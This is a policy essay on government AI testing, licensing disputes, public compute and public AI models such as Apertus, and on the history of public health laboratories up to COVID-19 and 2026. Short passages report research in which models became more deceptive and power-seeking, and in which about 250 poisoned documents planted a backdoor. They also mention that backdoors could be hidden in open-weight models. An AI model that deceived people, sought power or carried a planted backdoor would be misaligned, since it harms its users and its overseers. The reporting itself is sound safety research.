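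More testing may not be the best use of the money, either. Rob van der Veer, of the consultancy Software Improvement Group, told Goldman that AI models will remain fragile no matter how much testing they get. He supports testing, but thinks engineers should design each system on the assumption that its model can fail. For example, a hospital that keeps an AI agent away from its patient records is safer even if testers miss a flaw in the model.

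The main objection is that a developer may use good tests badly. Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on companies' safety teams to narrow their tests or give approval early to keep a release on schedule. They also argue that auditors who work with several companies can spot problems common to all of them, which would be hard for one company to do alone. If testing is optional, careful developers bear costs that less careful rivals avoid.

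Loesel wants the American centre to keep testing models before release, so the government would still need skilled staff. But he opposes giving officials the power to hold a model back.

### Whether testing turns into licensing

Writing in May 2026, when the White House was considering a review of new models before release, Loesel feared that any administration with control over releases would use it to extract concessions. Officials might first ask for proof that a model won't help build a cyber weapon, and a later administration might ask why the model disagrees with government policy.

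Loesel's main example is China, which began requiring internet platforms to register their algorithms in 2022. In 2023 it also required registration and security assessments for public AI services that generate text or images. Regulators then began to withhold approval until they were satisfied with a model's politics as well as its safety. China's example shows that a registry can grow into a licensing system, but its rules were compulsory from the start. AISI has tested frontier models since 2023 without gaining the power to block one, so Loesel goes too far when he calls the change inevitable.

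Politicians can influence a testing centre even without such a power. In spring 2026 the Trump administration dismissed the American centre's new head, Collin Burns, a former Anthropic employee, days after he started the job. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Goldman she was concerned that evaluations would be "another political tool that the administration wants to own and wield".

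President Trump signed an executive order on 2 June that asked developers to give the government up to 30 days' early access to their most capable models. The order disclaimed any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". A month earlier, however, the White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett had described a process in which companies would release models only once they were proven safe, "just like an FDA drug". Drug companies need the FDA's approval before they can sell a new medicine.

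The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that de facto licensing followed the order. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models. On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners, at the government's request. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch. By early August the administration had reportedly finished the detailed framework for early access but did not publish it.

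Adam Conner, who wrote the article for the left-leaning think tank, accepts that none of these steps was a licence by itself, but he argues that after Anthropic's experience, no developer could feel free to refuse a request. The secrecy also concerns him, because the administration could give the Republican National Committee a new model before an election and leave out the Democrats, and the public might never know.

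Some critics on the right had similar worries. Ball, who had defended the testing centre a year earlier, called the order a mistake and said it was "clearly teeing up the infrastructure for a model licensing regime". He also asked what the intelligence agencies could do in 30 days to make a model safer. Neil Chilson, who writes on technology policy, welcomed the rejection of licensing. But he pointed out that the order set no firm deadline for deciding whether a model needed review, which would let officials delay some companies more than others.

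David Sacks, President Trump's former chief AI adviser, defended the order. He pointed out that it expressly forbids a licensing system, and argued that it applies only to models with a real jump in hacking ability. He also thought 30 days was short enough for developers to take part without delaying their releases. OpenAI's experience partly supports him, since the company had approval for a broad launch within two weeks of the limited release.

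Whether this was licensing depends partly on the definition. The order did not make it illegal to release a model without permission, but a company may need permission in practice if it expects to be punished for releasing without it. Neither case settles whether the administration would punish a company for that, because OpenAI did as the government asked and the administration was already in a separate dispute with Anthropic. Still, a developer that had watched the government force a rival's models off the market would have good reason to wait for approval. "De facto licensing" is a fair description of how the administration treated GPT-5.6, though one release isn't enough to show that the practice will last.

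This is weaker evidence against having a government laboratory. The Commerce Department's power over Anthropic's models came from export law and would have existed even if the department had employed no testers. Closing the laboratory would leave officials with that power but less evidence about when to use it. The critics have a better argument about where the laboratory belongs. The American centre is part of the Commerce Department, so a developer that submits a model for testing gives it to the department that can block it. Developers might cooperate more readily with a laboratory in a separate agency.

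The Center for American Progress would let the government keep a power to restrict dangerous models, but wants Congress to define that power, require that its use be public, and let companies challenge it in court. In such a challenge, the government would need someone who could give the court evidence of what the model can do.

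## The case for public compute and publicly controlled models

A government can test AI models well and still depend on foreign companies for the models and the computers that run them. Some people consider this dependence dangerous in itself, because a supplier or its home government could cut the country off. The US government made Anthropic withdraw two models in June 2026, which gives this fear some basis. In October, Stan quoted a British minister as saying, "We cannot afford to rely entirely on technology built overseas."

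A state can protect itself by reserving supercomputer time for its testers and for safety researchers. It can go further and control a whole national computing facility, or build its own AI model, which usually requires such a facility as well.

| Degree of control | What it protects against | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Reserved computing time | Testers and researchers waiting in a queue, or losing out to paying customers | A developer refuses access to a model that runs only on its own servers |
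| National computing facility | A cloud company refusing service or raising its prices; sensitive data leaving the country | Foreign suppliers stop selling new chips |
| Publicly controlled model | A developer withdrawing or changing a model that public services rely on | The model falls so far behind that few people want to use it |

### Computing time for researchers

Britain's AI Research Resource gives researchers and small companies free time on two supercomputers. The UK government's *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK* lists 5,448 Nvidia chips for the larger one, Isambard-AI in Bristol, and 1,024 Intel chips for Dawn in Cambridge. Isambard-AI cost £225 million and opened in July 2025. The University of Bristol's *Stories from a sovereign AI supercomputer* reports that Isambard-AI served about 1,000 projects and more than 4,000 users in its first year, and that demand exceeded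 capacity in every call for applications.

The programme allocates time in GPU-hours (one chip running for one hour). Isambard-AI can supply about 48 million a year (5,448 chips × 8,760 hours). A first-time user can get up to 10,000. *AIRR compute opportunity*, from the British research funding agency UKRI, offers up to 1.4 million to a single project, or about 3% of Isambard-AI's annual supply. Its priority subjects include nuclear fusion and medical research but not AI safety, so safety researchers without reserved time would have to compete with researchers in those fields.

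Geodesic Research, working with AISI, used Isambard-AI to test whether stories about dangerous AI make models behave worse. The team trained models from scratch to control all of their training data, and added invented news, research articles and fiction about AI. Models trained on stories of bad AI became more deceptive and power-seeking. Stories of good AI had the opposite effect, and produced a strong improvement even when they made up only 0.1% of the training data.

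In the other study, AISI, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute found that an attacker could plant a backdoor, a hidden weakness that the attacker can use later, by adding about 250 malicious documents to a model's training data. That number was enough across a wide range of model sizes, although most researchers had assumed that larger models would need proportionally more.

Neither team could have done this by sending questions to a finished commercial model. Safety research therefore needs some computing power for training, though the government doesn't necessarily have to supply it. Anthropic could have run the second study on its own machines. But if developers supplied all the computers, they would decide which studies went ahead.

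The American programme relies more on companies. Partners in the pilot of the National AI Research Resource included Nvidia, OpenAI and Microsoft. The pilot was due to expire in January 2026 but is now becoming permanent, according to Government Executive (2026). The National Science Foundation, which runs the programme, counts more than 800 research projects and over 25 private partners. In September the San Diego Supercomputer Center (2026) announced it would receive $35 million over five years to run the programme's operations centre. That is $7 million a year for coordination and support, too little to buy a large supercomputer. The programme gives academics computing time they could not otherwise afford, but it does little to protect the country from the companies that help supply the programme.

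### National machines and foreign chips

A national facility can keep sensitive data within the country. Prima Mente, a British start-up developing a blood test for dementia, trained a model with 100 billion parameters on Isambard-AI, and considered a British machine critical because the work used NHS patient data. It received a million GPU-hours through the government's Sovereign AI Fund, which backs British AI start-ups. The fund is worth £500 million, according to the University of Bristol's *Isambard-AI supercomputer powers £500m UK Sovereign AI fund*. In the October 2026 package, the fund and a related purchasing scheme received another £120 million between them, the same amount as AISI.

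These projects use the same chips that safety researchers want, and the supply has not grown yet. In a written answer to Parliament in April 2026, Narayan gave the same chip counts for both machines as at their launch nine months earlier (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The government plans to spend up to £2 billion on public compute by 2030, which would pay for a new supercomputer in Edinburgh and expand the AI Research Resource twentyfold.

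The European Union is planning on a larger scale. It already has JUPITER, the fifth most powerful supercomputer in the world according to EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026), and a second machine of that class is due in 2027. In July 2026 the European Commission invited bids to build up to seven "AI gigafactories", very large data centres for training and running AI models. Four would have at least 75,000 advanced chips each and three at least 100,000, according to Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026). Together, all seven would have at least 600,000 chips, about 110 times as many as Isambard-AI.

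The Commission hopes for €30 billion of investment, of which up to €10 billion would be public. So far only about €1 billion of EU money is committed, and member states must at least match it. The rest of the EU's share depends on a budget that the member states have not agreed on.

Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026) explains that private investors would pay to build the gigafactories, while public authorities would promise to buy computing time but would not own the sites. The EU's promise is limited to 17% of the cost of each site's computing equipment. If member states matched that, the public would cover about a third of the cost, and the operator would have to find other customers for the remaining capacity. The tender allows the big cloud companies to be major customers, and the services they sell from the sites may be exempt from the rules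 on European control. Europe could therefore end up supporting data centres that depend on the American companies it wanted to rely on less.

The plan is also slow. El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE* (2026) reported that the Commission has moved the deadline for bids from 12 November to 3 December and then to 30 December, partly to give bidders for the larger sites more time. Winners have up to 18 months after signing to start operations, so the first site may not open until 2028.

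Even then, the chips will be American, as Stan (2026) notes in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid*. The Commission has signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to secure supplies, according to the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform's *EU AI Gigafactories call open until 12 November* (2026), but a letter from a company cannot override an American export ban. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes using chips as leverage by allowing countries to import the most advanced ones only if an international agency has certified their AI rules.

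A national facility still gives a country more time to respond. A cloud company can close an account in a day, whereas chips already in a British or German building would normally keep working after an export ban. The country would lose capacity gradually, as its chips wore out and newer models became too large to run on them.

### Switzerland's public model

Switzerland has gone further than most countries and built a model with public money. Two federal universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, developed Apertus with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS) and released it in September 2025 in two sizes, 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. Most open-weight developers publish only the trained model, but the Swiss team also publishes the training data, the code and a charter of the principles the model should follow.

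The team trained Apertus on Alps, a public supercomputer with 10,752 Nvidia chips, according to its first technical report, *Apertus* (2025). EPFL's *Apertus* reports that this and related models took more than 10 million GPU-hours, roughly a tenth of what Alps can supply in a year. At an assumed rental price of $3 per GPU-hour, that would cost about $30 million, not counting salaries. An update in July 2026 enabled the models to understand images and sound. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) reports training the smaller model on about 4 trillion additional tokens (fragments of text, images and sound) and the larger one on about 2 trillion.

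Apertus is useful for some government work. The canton of Ticino uses it to translate official documents, and its migration office benefits most because it handles personal papers in several languages and has to keep them private. No company can withdraw the model or change its terms. *Has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype* (Ibrahim, 2026) reports more than four million downloads and at least 70 known deployments outside the project. But when Liip, a Zurich company, tested Apertus for answering citizens' questions, it found too many statements that the sources did not support, and it had not yet used the model in any client's project for that reason.

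An engineer at another company that works with Apertus estimated that the first version was about two years behind the best American models when it came out. A rough calculation of training compute fits this estimate. Training a language model takes about six calculations per parameter for each token that it reads:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The larger Apertus model has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, which required about 6.3 × 10²⁴ calculations. Belfield estimates that training OpenAI's GPT-4, released two and a half years earlier, took 2 × 10²⁵, about three times as many. The Swiss team also left out data with restrictive licences and respected website owners' requests not to use their pages, and both choices probably reduced the model's performance somewhat.

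The developers do not see this gap as a failure. Imanol Schlag, one of the project's leaders, told CSCS (2026) that Apertus "is not about competing with frontier models from private companies". That position is reasonable for translation in Ticino, but it would be less reassuring to a government that had lost access to frontier models and needed one to find flaws in its software before attackers did.

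### The argument for a public option

Apertus is an example of what some writers call a public option, a publicly run service that people can choose instead of a private one. The position paper *If open source is to win, it must go public* (2025) compares AI to highways, libraries and water. It argues that publishing a model does not by itself give everyone access, because people still need computers to run it and skilled staff to adapt it. It therefore calls for public funding for all of these, and for publicly accountable institutions, such as national laboratories and universities, to host the models.

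A publicly controlled model can be useful even if better private models exist. If a private supplier doubles its prices or drops a language that few customers speak, a public body can switch to the public model. The possibility of switching may also discourage the supplier from making such changes. This works only if the public model is good enough for the task, which has to be judged case by case.

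Another argument for public models is that the principles behind their behaviour can be open to inspection and debate, while a company can change its model's rules whenever it likes. But public control gives politicians a way to influence the model's answers. The Swiss arrangement offers some protection, since universities run the project and anyone can examine the data or make their own version of the model.

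A public laboratory could give users most of these benefits by hosting an open-weight model built by someone else, so the state would not need to train its own.

### The cost of the frontier and the case for pooling

A model as good as the best commercial ones would cost a country far more. Developers rarely publish the cost of a training run, so governments have to plan from estimates. In 2024, Belfield expected frontier training runs to cost billions of dollars soon and then tens of billions. By 2030, a run of 2 × 10²⁹ calculations might be possible, about 30,000 times as many as were used to train Apertus. It would need tens of millions of the Nvidia H100 chips common in 2024 and cumulative investment of hundreds of billions of dollars. Belfield acknowledges that better algorithms or limits on electricity could make this projection wrong.

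Existing public machines are too small to compete in training frontier models. The Swiss team's chips, the same type as Isambard-AI's, each processed about 5,500 tokens a second with the 8-billion-parameter model, or about 2.6 × 10¹⁴ calculations a second by the formula above. At that speed, all of Isambard-AI would need more than two years to complete 10²⁶ calculations, which Belfield treated as the frontier in 2024, and all 4,000 of its users would have to stop work in the meantime. The gigafactories would be much faster, but their 600,000 chips would be spread over seven or more sites and shared with paying customers.

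The usual model for pooling AI capacity is CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva where member states share particle accelerators that none of them would have built alone. Belfield proposes a partnership of the United States, its allies and private companies that would carry out frontier training runs in highly secure facilities. The partners would start with a pilot project and invest more if it went well. Later they would bring in the remaining frontier projects and seek agreements with rival countries. Belfield thinks such a project could be safer and more legitimate than a race between companies or between states.

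A more modest kind of pooling would share only computing time. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) recommends public computing facilities for people who adapt and run open models. Development banks would help pay for access in poorer countries, and independent reviewers would help decide who gets computing time.

CERN is an imperfect template for the more ambitious plan. Its accelerators stay useful for decades and its scientists publish their results, whereas a frontier model can be out of date within a year and the partners would want to keep its weights secret. They would also have to agree on where to store the weights and who could use the model in a crisis. The United States would lead under Belfield's plan, so a British minister worried about being cut off by Washington would still have reason to worry. A European project would avoid this problem, but the Commission has not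 yet chosen any gigafactory sites, even though 18 countries have signed the purchasing agreement. Merging all frontier projects would also leave governments with no independent developer whose safety results they could compare with their own.

Pooling makes more sense for testing. Several small countries could share one secure laboratory, and none of them would need to train anything large.

### Running open-weight models at home

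Governments can guard against a cut-off more cheaply by downloading a good open-weight model and running it on their own computers. The developer cannot take back the copy, even if it stops releasing new versions. The best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by months rather than years, according to AISI's measurements.

Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Buy versus Build an LLM*, compare the options.

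Paying to use a company's model over the internet is the quickest option and needs almost no hardware, but the government must rely on the company for security and availability and send data outside its own networks. Training a model from scratch gives the government the most control and costs the most. Adapting an open model costs far less and still leaves the government in control of the result. AI Singapore did this for one version of its SEA-LION models, which it adapted from Apertus. Some of these researchers helped build Apertus or SEA-LION, so they have first-hand knowledge of the work but are not neutral about its value.

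The main weakness of this approach is that a government cannot check what went into the model, because most open-weight developers do not publish their training data. If about 250 documents are enough to create a backdoor, a foreign developer or a third party could hide one in a model that a ministry later installs. A fully open model like Apertus has an advantage because outsiders can search its training data, although finding 250 bad documents among trillions of words would still be hard. For most other purposes, a country would get a more capable model for less money by adapting an open-weight one.

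### How much of this safety testing needs

Only open-weight models take much public compute to test, and even they do not need a national supercomputer. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, would fill 1,000 gigabytes. Each chip in the Isambard-AI supercomputer has 96 gigabytes of fast memory, so 11 chips could just hold the model. Using 16 chips, or 0.3% of the machine, would leave room for the model's working data. In an emergency, testers might run 100 copies at once to search for a dangerous behaviour quickly, which would take 1,600 chips, or nearly 30% of the machine.

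The most sensitive tests need separate hardware, since a university machine with thousands of users is a poor place to keep a developer's secret weights. The Federation of American Scientists estimated that a secure facility would need at most 512 chips. At Isambard-AI's average cost per chip, 512 chips would cost about £21 million, and protection against foreign spies would add substantially to that.

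Safety testing requires reserved computing time and perhaps a small secure facility. A national supercomputer is convenient for this, but a government could also rent the time under a contract that guaranteed access in a crisis. Testing does not require a publicly controlled frontier model. Testers who use AI to write test problems or read records can keep an open-weight model as a backup in case a commercial one becomes unavailable.

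The best safety argument for building models is that staff learn from doing it. Staff who have trained a model know where training goes wrong and can ask a developer better questions. They can gain much of this experience without a budget of billions, either from small models, as the Geodesic team did, or from a project the size of Apertus.

Larger programmes, such as support for start-ups, models for Welsh or Romansh, and European data centres, may be good uses of public money, but they are industrial or cultural policy, and a government should not count them as spending on safety. They can make testing harder if they take up the computing capacity that testers need. Priority access for AISI is most useful if it includes the right to interrupt other users' work in an emergency.

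## Public health laboratories in England, the United States and Germany

Governments have run laboratories to test for infectious diseases for more than a century, and some later cut them or handed them over to others. When COVID-19 spread in early 2020, the United States and the United Kingdom struggled to test people for it, even though international reviews had rated them the best prepared countries for an epidemic. Germany, which had ranked lower, expanded its testing quickly.

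In *Giants on Clay Feet*, the historian Kirchhelle (2022) looked for the reasons in the history of each country's public health laboratories. Local laboratories do everyday work such as testing patients, food and water for common infections. Specialist reference laboratories confirm difficult results and set the standard for the others. Kirchhelle argues that from the 1970s Britain and America built up admired national centres while their local laboratories shrank, and that the centres' reputation hid the loss.

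### England's network and its break-up in 2003

England's public health laboratory network began as a defence against germ warfare. In 1934 the Committee of Imperial Defence, which prepared the country for war, feared that Britain's scattered laboratories could not deal with a bacteriological attack. A week before Britain declared war in September 1939, the government started an emergency service of 19 laboratories across England and Wales, with a central laboratory in Oxford.

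The tests were free, and doctors and health officials soon used them heavily. The service handled 929 samples in October 1939 and 247,214 in December 1941. No germ attack came, but the laboratories used the same methods and pooled their results, so they could detect links between outbreaks in different towns that a local investigator would have missed.

The government kept the service after the war and renamed it the Public Health Laboratory Service. It grew for more than 20 years, shrank slowly for the next 30, and then lost most of its laboratories at once.

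| Year | Laboratories in the network | What had happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1939 | 19 | The emergency service started |
| 1953 | 50 | The peacetime service had grown from 28 in 1947 |
| 1969 | 63 | The network reached its largest size |
| 1985 | 52 | The service had closed laboratories to save money |
| 1996 | 49 | Budget pressure continued |
| 2003 | 9 | The NHS took over 38 local laboratories |
| 2013 | 8 | The network became part of Public Health England |

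In 1969, 42 of the 63 laboratories did general bacteriology for the hospital they were in and also investigated infections in the surrounding area. The hospital work brought in money and gave the staff early news of what was spreading. It also annoyed the NHS's own pathologists, who accused the service of poaching their work. A review that year advised against combining the two jobs any further, and the service had to close 13 laboratories over the next ten years.

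In 1974 an NHS reorganisation abolished the posts of the medical officers of health, the local doctors who had led most outbreak investigations. About 400 experienced public health doctors retired early or moved to other work. British officials tried to make up for the loss by copying the Centers for Disease Control (CDC), the American agency in Atlanta that gathers disease reports from the whole country, analyses them and sends experts to outbreaks. The British version opened in 1977 as part of the laboratory service.

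A government review in 1985 went further and proposed giving all 52 laboratories to the NHS, which would have left the service as little more than a national centre. James Howie, a former director of the service, objected that NHS district authorities had neither the incentive nor the powers to investigate diseases beyond their own areas. The Thatcher government dropped the idea after protests from doctors and the arrival of AIDS.

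The Blair government did much the same thing in 2003. Its chief medical officer, Liam Donaldson, wanted a single agency to deal with infections, chemicals and radiation, and cited the 2001 anthrax attacks in the United States. The new Health Protection Agency kept nine laboratories, and the other 38 went to the NHS.

The transfer kept the laboratories in the public sector, but they now answered to NHS managers, who had to choose between tests for their own patients and tests that might reveal an outbreak elsewhere. The government guaranteed money for the public health work only until April 2005. A 2006 review of NHS laboratories could not identify who would make hospitals pay for it after that.

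The drop from 47 laboratories to 9 therefore exaggerates how much equipment and skill England lost that year. The public health agency could ask NHS laboratories for help and pay them for extra tests, but it no longer controlled what they practised or how much spare capacity they kept.

The agency's core budget then fell from £193 million in 2009–10 to £142 million in 2012–13, and its staff from 4,100 to 3,700. In 2013 it became part of Public Health England, which reported directly to the health department and had lost 30% of its funding by 2017. Kirchhelle concludes that just before the pandemic, England's public health laboratory network was smaller than at any time since 1939. This is true of the laboratories that Public Health England controlled, but the NHS still had many more.

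### American state laboratories and short-lived money

In the United States, the states have always been responsible for controlling infections. By 1914, 47 of the 48 states reported having public health laboratories. The CDC, which grew out of a wartime malaria programme in 1946, never controlled these laboratories. Its motto was "We exist to serve the states," and it offered them specialist tests, training and rapid help during outbreaks.

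In 1973–74, state and local public health laboratories made up 392 of the country's more than 12,000 laboratories and did about 2% of all tests. They mattered because they looked for rare diseases and tested people who could not pay, work that earned commercial laboratories little.

Staffing at US state public health laboratories peaked at 6,598 budgeted posts in 1975 and fell 15% to 5,603 by 1982. About 11% of posts were vacant in 1979, so the laboratories had fewer staff than these figures suggest. Federal cuts under President Reagan then led states to cut their own spending. In a 1992 survey, 22 of 23 state laboratories reported hiring freezes or lost posts, and 12 states had nobody assigned to monitor foodborne disease.

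That year nearly half of the state laboratory directors surveyed said some form of privatisation was under discussion. Private companies could do common tests in bulk for less, partly because they did not have to maintain skills for rare diseases or spare capacity for emergencies. Suppose a state laboratory does 100,000 routine tests a year at $10 each, and also spends $500,000 on specialists. It has to charge $15 a test to cover its costs. If a company charging $12 takes half the routine work, the cost of the specialists rises from $5 to $10 a test, and the state laboratory has to charge $20. More customers will leave. The company may be no more efficient at the routine tests, and the state still has to pay for its specialists.

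Crises raised funding temporarily. After the anthrax attacks of 2001, Congress passed a $2.9 billion bioterrorism bill, with $1.1 billion for preparedness, disease surveillance, networks and extra hospital capacity. Many laboratories bought new equipment, hired staff and began to offer tests around the clock. But this funding peaked in 2004, and more than half of the states cut their public health budgets between 2003 and 2004. Some states also complained that work on anthrax and smallpox took staff away from everyday infections. By 2007, 64% of state laboratories said they had too few staff.

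The pattern was similar after the swine flu pandemic of 2009. Congress and the Obama administration provided $5.8 billion, but most of it paid for vaccination and little reached laboratories. State and local health departments lost more than 44,000 jobs between 2008 and 2010, as the financial crisis reduced state budgets. A laboratory can buy a machine with a one-off grant, but if it uses the grant to hire staff, it may have to dismiss them a few years later.

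American testing for swine flu nevertheless went well. Within two weeks of identifying the new virus, the CDC had designed a test, obtained emergency authorisation and begun distributing it. The agency had already invested in a flu test that it could modify quickly, and the country had stockpiled testing chemicals. Staff from 44 public health laboratories came to the CDC for training within days. University, hospital and private laboratories could also make their own tests and check them against a published standard, which kept public laboratories from being overwhelmed.

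### Germany's stronger centre and surviving local laboratories

After the war, West Germany returned most of the responsibility for public health to its states and cities because the Nazi government had centralised it and used it for racial policy. The country had about 500 local health offices, many with their own laboratories, and the federal government had little expertise in infectious disease.

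For decades this worked badly. Officials coordinated poorly, doctors failed to report cases, and many public health jobs stayed empty because the pay and prestige were low. An outside assessment in 1991 called the public health services "something of a poor relation." Excluding AIDS, West Germany's death rate from infectious diseases was more than 40% higher than East Germany's. Before Germany's recovery, the number of doctors in West German public health services also fell by a third, from 4,900 in 1970 to 3,300 in 1996.

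In 1993 Germans learned that around 2,000 haemophiliacs and 600 people who had received transfusions had caught HIV from contaminated blood products. In response, the government dissolved the Federal Health Office the next year and made the Robert Koch Institute in Berlin the main national centre for infectious disease. A senior scientist from the CDC advised the institute, which started a weekly bulletin and trained its own outbreak investigators on the American model.

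In 1995 the institute also set up a national network of reference laboratories, which had 59 members by 2015. They belonged to universities, states, the federal government and private institutes, and stayed independent. The Robert Koch Institute gave them money and audited their work. In return, they developed tests, kept samples of microbes for comparison, and trained and checked other laboratories.

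Germany strengthened its centre without the cuts to local laboratories that came with similar reforms in Britain. Kirchhelle attributes this to the constitution more than to foresight. Under the principle of subsidiarity, the federal government should act only where states and cities cannot manage alone. The states could resist losing power, so the federal government had to offer them money to accept a stronger centre. When it tried to centralise further in 2005, they refused.

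Between 2000 and 2015, Germany spent a fairly steady 3.3% to 3.5% of its rising health budget on prevention and public health. The American share fell from about 3.2% in 2002 to 2.7% in 2014. England's public health spending fell from £3.5 billion in 2015–16 to slightly over £3 billion five years later, after adjusting for inflation. The countries count this spending differently, so the trends are safer to compare than the levels. The German system also had drawbacks. The Robert Koch Institute could not match the American or British centres at tracking disease, and an outbreak of *E. coli* in 2011 showed that the states still communicated poorly.

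### The faulty American test kit

The CDC began work on a test for the new coronavirus in early January 2020. It gave the job to a research laboratory with two or three scientists and an annual budget of $200,000 to $300,000, according to *CDC's Internal Control Weaknesses Led to Its Initial COVID-19 Test Kit Failure* (2023), an audit by the US health department's inspector general. The laboratory studied coronaviruses such as SARS, but it was not set up to make test kits and had no written procedures for doing so. The CDC's influenza laboratory, which produces a flu test every year, had such procedures.

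On 15 January the lead scientist asked for about 20 more people, including specialists in manufacturing and quality control. About 13 came, some part-time. Other parts of the CDC were reluctant to lend staff during the emergency. The lead scientist had to manage the project, do much of the laboratory work and later investigate what had gone wrong.

The CDC was also short of laboratory space. A second CDC laboratory was making the ingredients of the kit when the team needed artificial viral material to check that the test worked. The laboratory would not normally make both at the same time, because a trace of viral material in the kit can cause a false positive. Outside manufacturers could not help for at least two weeks, so the laboratory agreed to make both, with extra precautions.

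The team also had four different versions of its quality control instructions. It used one to check the first small batch, sent others to the two offices that had to approve the test, and gave a fourth to the laboratories that would use it. The CDC shipped kits to 110 public health laboratories before finishing its quality checks.

The kit tested for three short stretches of the virus's genes, called N1, N2 and N3. When the public health laboratories tried it on samples that contained no virus, some got positive signals. In December 2021 CDC scientists published *Analysis of the initial lot of the CDC 2019-Novel Coronavirus*, which found two faults. Artificial viral material had contaminated the N1 part while the ingredients were in a research laboratory for quality checks. The N3 part had a design flaw that let two of its own pieces of DNA stick together and set off the signal.

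The CDC had included three targets partly so that the test would still work if the virus mutated. It solved the problem by removing one of them, N3. *US CDC Real-Time Reverse Transcription PCR Panel*, a paper on the test's performance, compared results for 2,437 samples with and without N3, and the positive and negative results agreed completely.

Public health laboratories had the corrected kit by 28 February, seven weeks after China published the virus's genome. The watchdog noted that the CDC had worked faster than in earlier epidemics. But correcting the kit took about three weeks. If an infection is spreading unchecked and cases double every four days, for example, they grow about 38-fold in that time (2^(21/4) ≈ 38).

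The country had more than a hundred laboratories ready to use the kit, but they offered little protection because they all depended on the same design. Having several laboratories is a safeguard only if some of them can use a different test.

### Rules that delayed other laboratories

Some hospital, university and commercial laboratories could have used their own tests. In ordinary times American laboratories often did this without permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical tests, but they needed its authorisation after the government declared an emergency. The CDC also limited testing at first to a narrow group of people with known exposure, so doctors missed infections already spreading in the community.

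The FDA changed its policy on 29 February, the day after the corrected kit reached the public laboratories. The new policy let qualified laboratories that had developed and checked their own tests use them before receiving authorisation, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Early Development and Regulation of Diagnostic Testing for COVID-19*. For most of February, the United States had relied on a single test that many laboratories could not use, while rules held back other tests that might have replaced it.

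In *Lessons From COVID-19*, a report for the conservative Heritage Foundation, Sluzala and Haislmaier (2022) treat this as mainly a failure of regulation. They blame inflexible rules, too much central control, and unclear law about tests that laboratories develop themselves. They also point out that the government had no way to use laboratories that did not normally test patients. Their account fits the events of February well. The United States had skilled people and suitable machines outside government, and more money for state laboratories would not have removed the need for permission.

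But the looser rules also let some unreliable tests onto the market. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *FDA Repeatedly Adapted Emergency Use Authorization Policies* (2022) examined the changes that the FDA made between January and May 2020. According to MedTech Dive, the report found that the FDA had made "calculated decisions" to increase the supply of tests, sometimes sacrificing accuracy.

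The 2009 arrangement avoided much of this problem by letting outside laboratories check their own tests against a published standard. It still depended on a public laboratory that could produce the standard quickly. The CDC could do this for influenza in 2009 but had trouble doing it for a coronavirus in 2020.

### England and Germany in the first months of COVID-19

On 16 January 2020, scientists at Berlin's Charité university hospital announced a working test for the new coronavirus. The World Health Organization adopted it and had shipped more than 1.4 million tests by the end of February, according to the British news site Reaction. Public Health England chose to develop its own test, which Reaction says started about a month later.

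England's main difficulty was that its laboratories could not do enough tests. The public health agency controlled only a few laboratories, and on 12 March the government stopped testing people with mild symptoms outside hospital. This saved tests for the sickest patients, but officials could no longer trace the virus from one person to the next.

The government then set up very large "Lighthouse" laboratories in Milton Keynes, Cheshire and Glasgow with the help of companies and universities. Private contractors such as Immensa joined later. The new sites greatly increased the number of tests, but they had to recruit people, install machines and arrange deliveries during the epidemic, and they had no experience of working with local contact-tracing teams. Britain reached its target of 100,000 tests a day only at the end of April. Prospect's *Inside Germany's Covid-19 testing masterclass*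 (2020) observed that the first wave had already peaked by then.

Germany decided early to pay commercial laboratories for COVID-19 tests. By late March, German laboratories were doing roughly 350,000 tests a week, several times as many as British ones. Local health offices used the results to trace contacts. Prospect spoke to Rainer Schwertz, who led the public health department in a district of over 600,000 people around Heidelberg. By 1 May, recoveries there had exceeded new cases for four weeks.

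This was one district, and the success did not last. A case study of the German response by Wieler, Rexroth and Gottschalk, two of them from the Robert Koch Institute, describes a major surge in cases and deaths that began in October 2020 and was still out of control in January 2021. Plentiful testing helped Germany through the spring, but it could not replace restrictions on contact or people's willingness to follow them.

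Germany's experience, too, only partly supports the idea that governments should do their own testing. A university hospital designed the test, and commercial laboratories did much of the work. The public part of the system decided early to pay for the tests, and it had local staff who could act on the results.

### The 2026 pause in American reference tests

By early April 2026 the CDC had paused 31 of the specialist tests it does for the states (Wisconsin Public Radio, 2026), and by the end of the month the number had risen to 32. They included tests for rabies and for poxviruses, the family that includes mpox. The CDC had paused tests before, but never so many at once.

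The government called the pause a routine quality review. The CDC had been checking its tests since 2024, in response to criticism of its laboratories during the pandemic. But its staff had fallen by 20% to 25% in the past year, according to estimates in Newsday, and former employees said the rabies and poxvirus laboratories had lost about half their staff. In a letter to the health secretary, the Democratic senator Markey (2026) rejected the official explanation and blamed the staff cuts.

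Scott Becker, who leads the association of American public health laboratories, told CIDRAP News (*State public health labs step up as CDC pauses testing*) that the CDC's pause in testing had nothing to do with the cuts. But he told Newsday that the reason was not entirely clear and that staff shortages could also lead a laboratory to stop a test.

Both explanations are probably partly right. The review began before the staff cuts, so the cuts cannot have caused it, but a laboratory that has lost half its staff will find it harder to finish a review and resume testing. KFF Health News reported in *CDC Puts Rabies And Pox Virus Testing On Hold As Staff Dwindles* (2026) that by July the rabies team would have only one person qualified to advise state and local officials, and the poxvirus team would have none.

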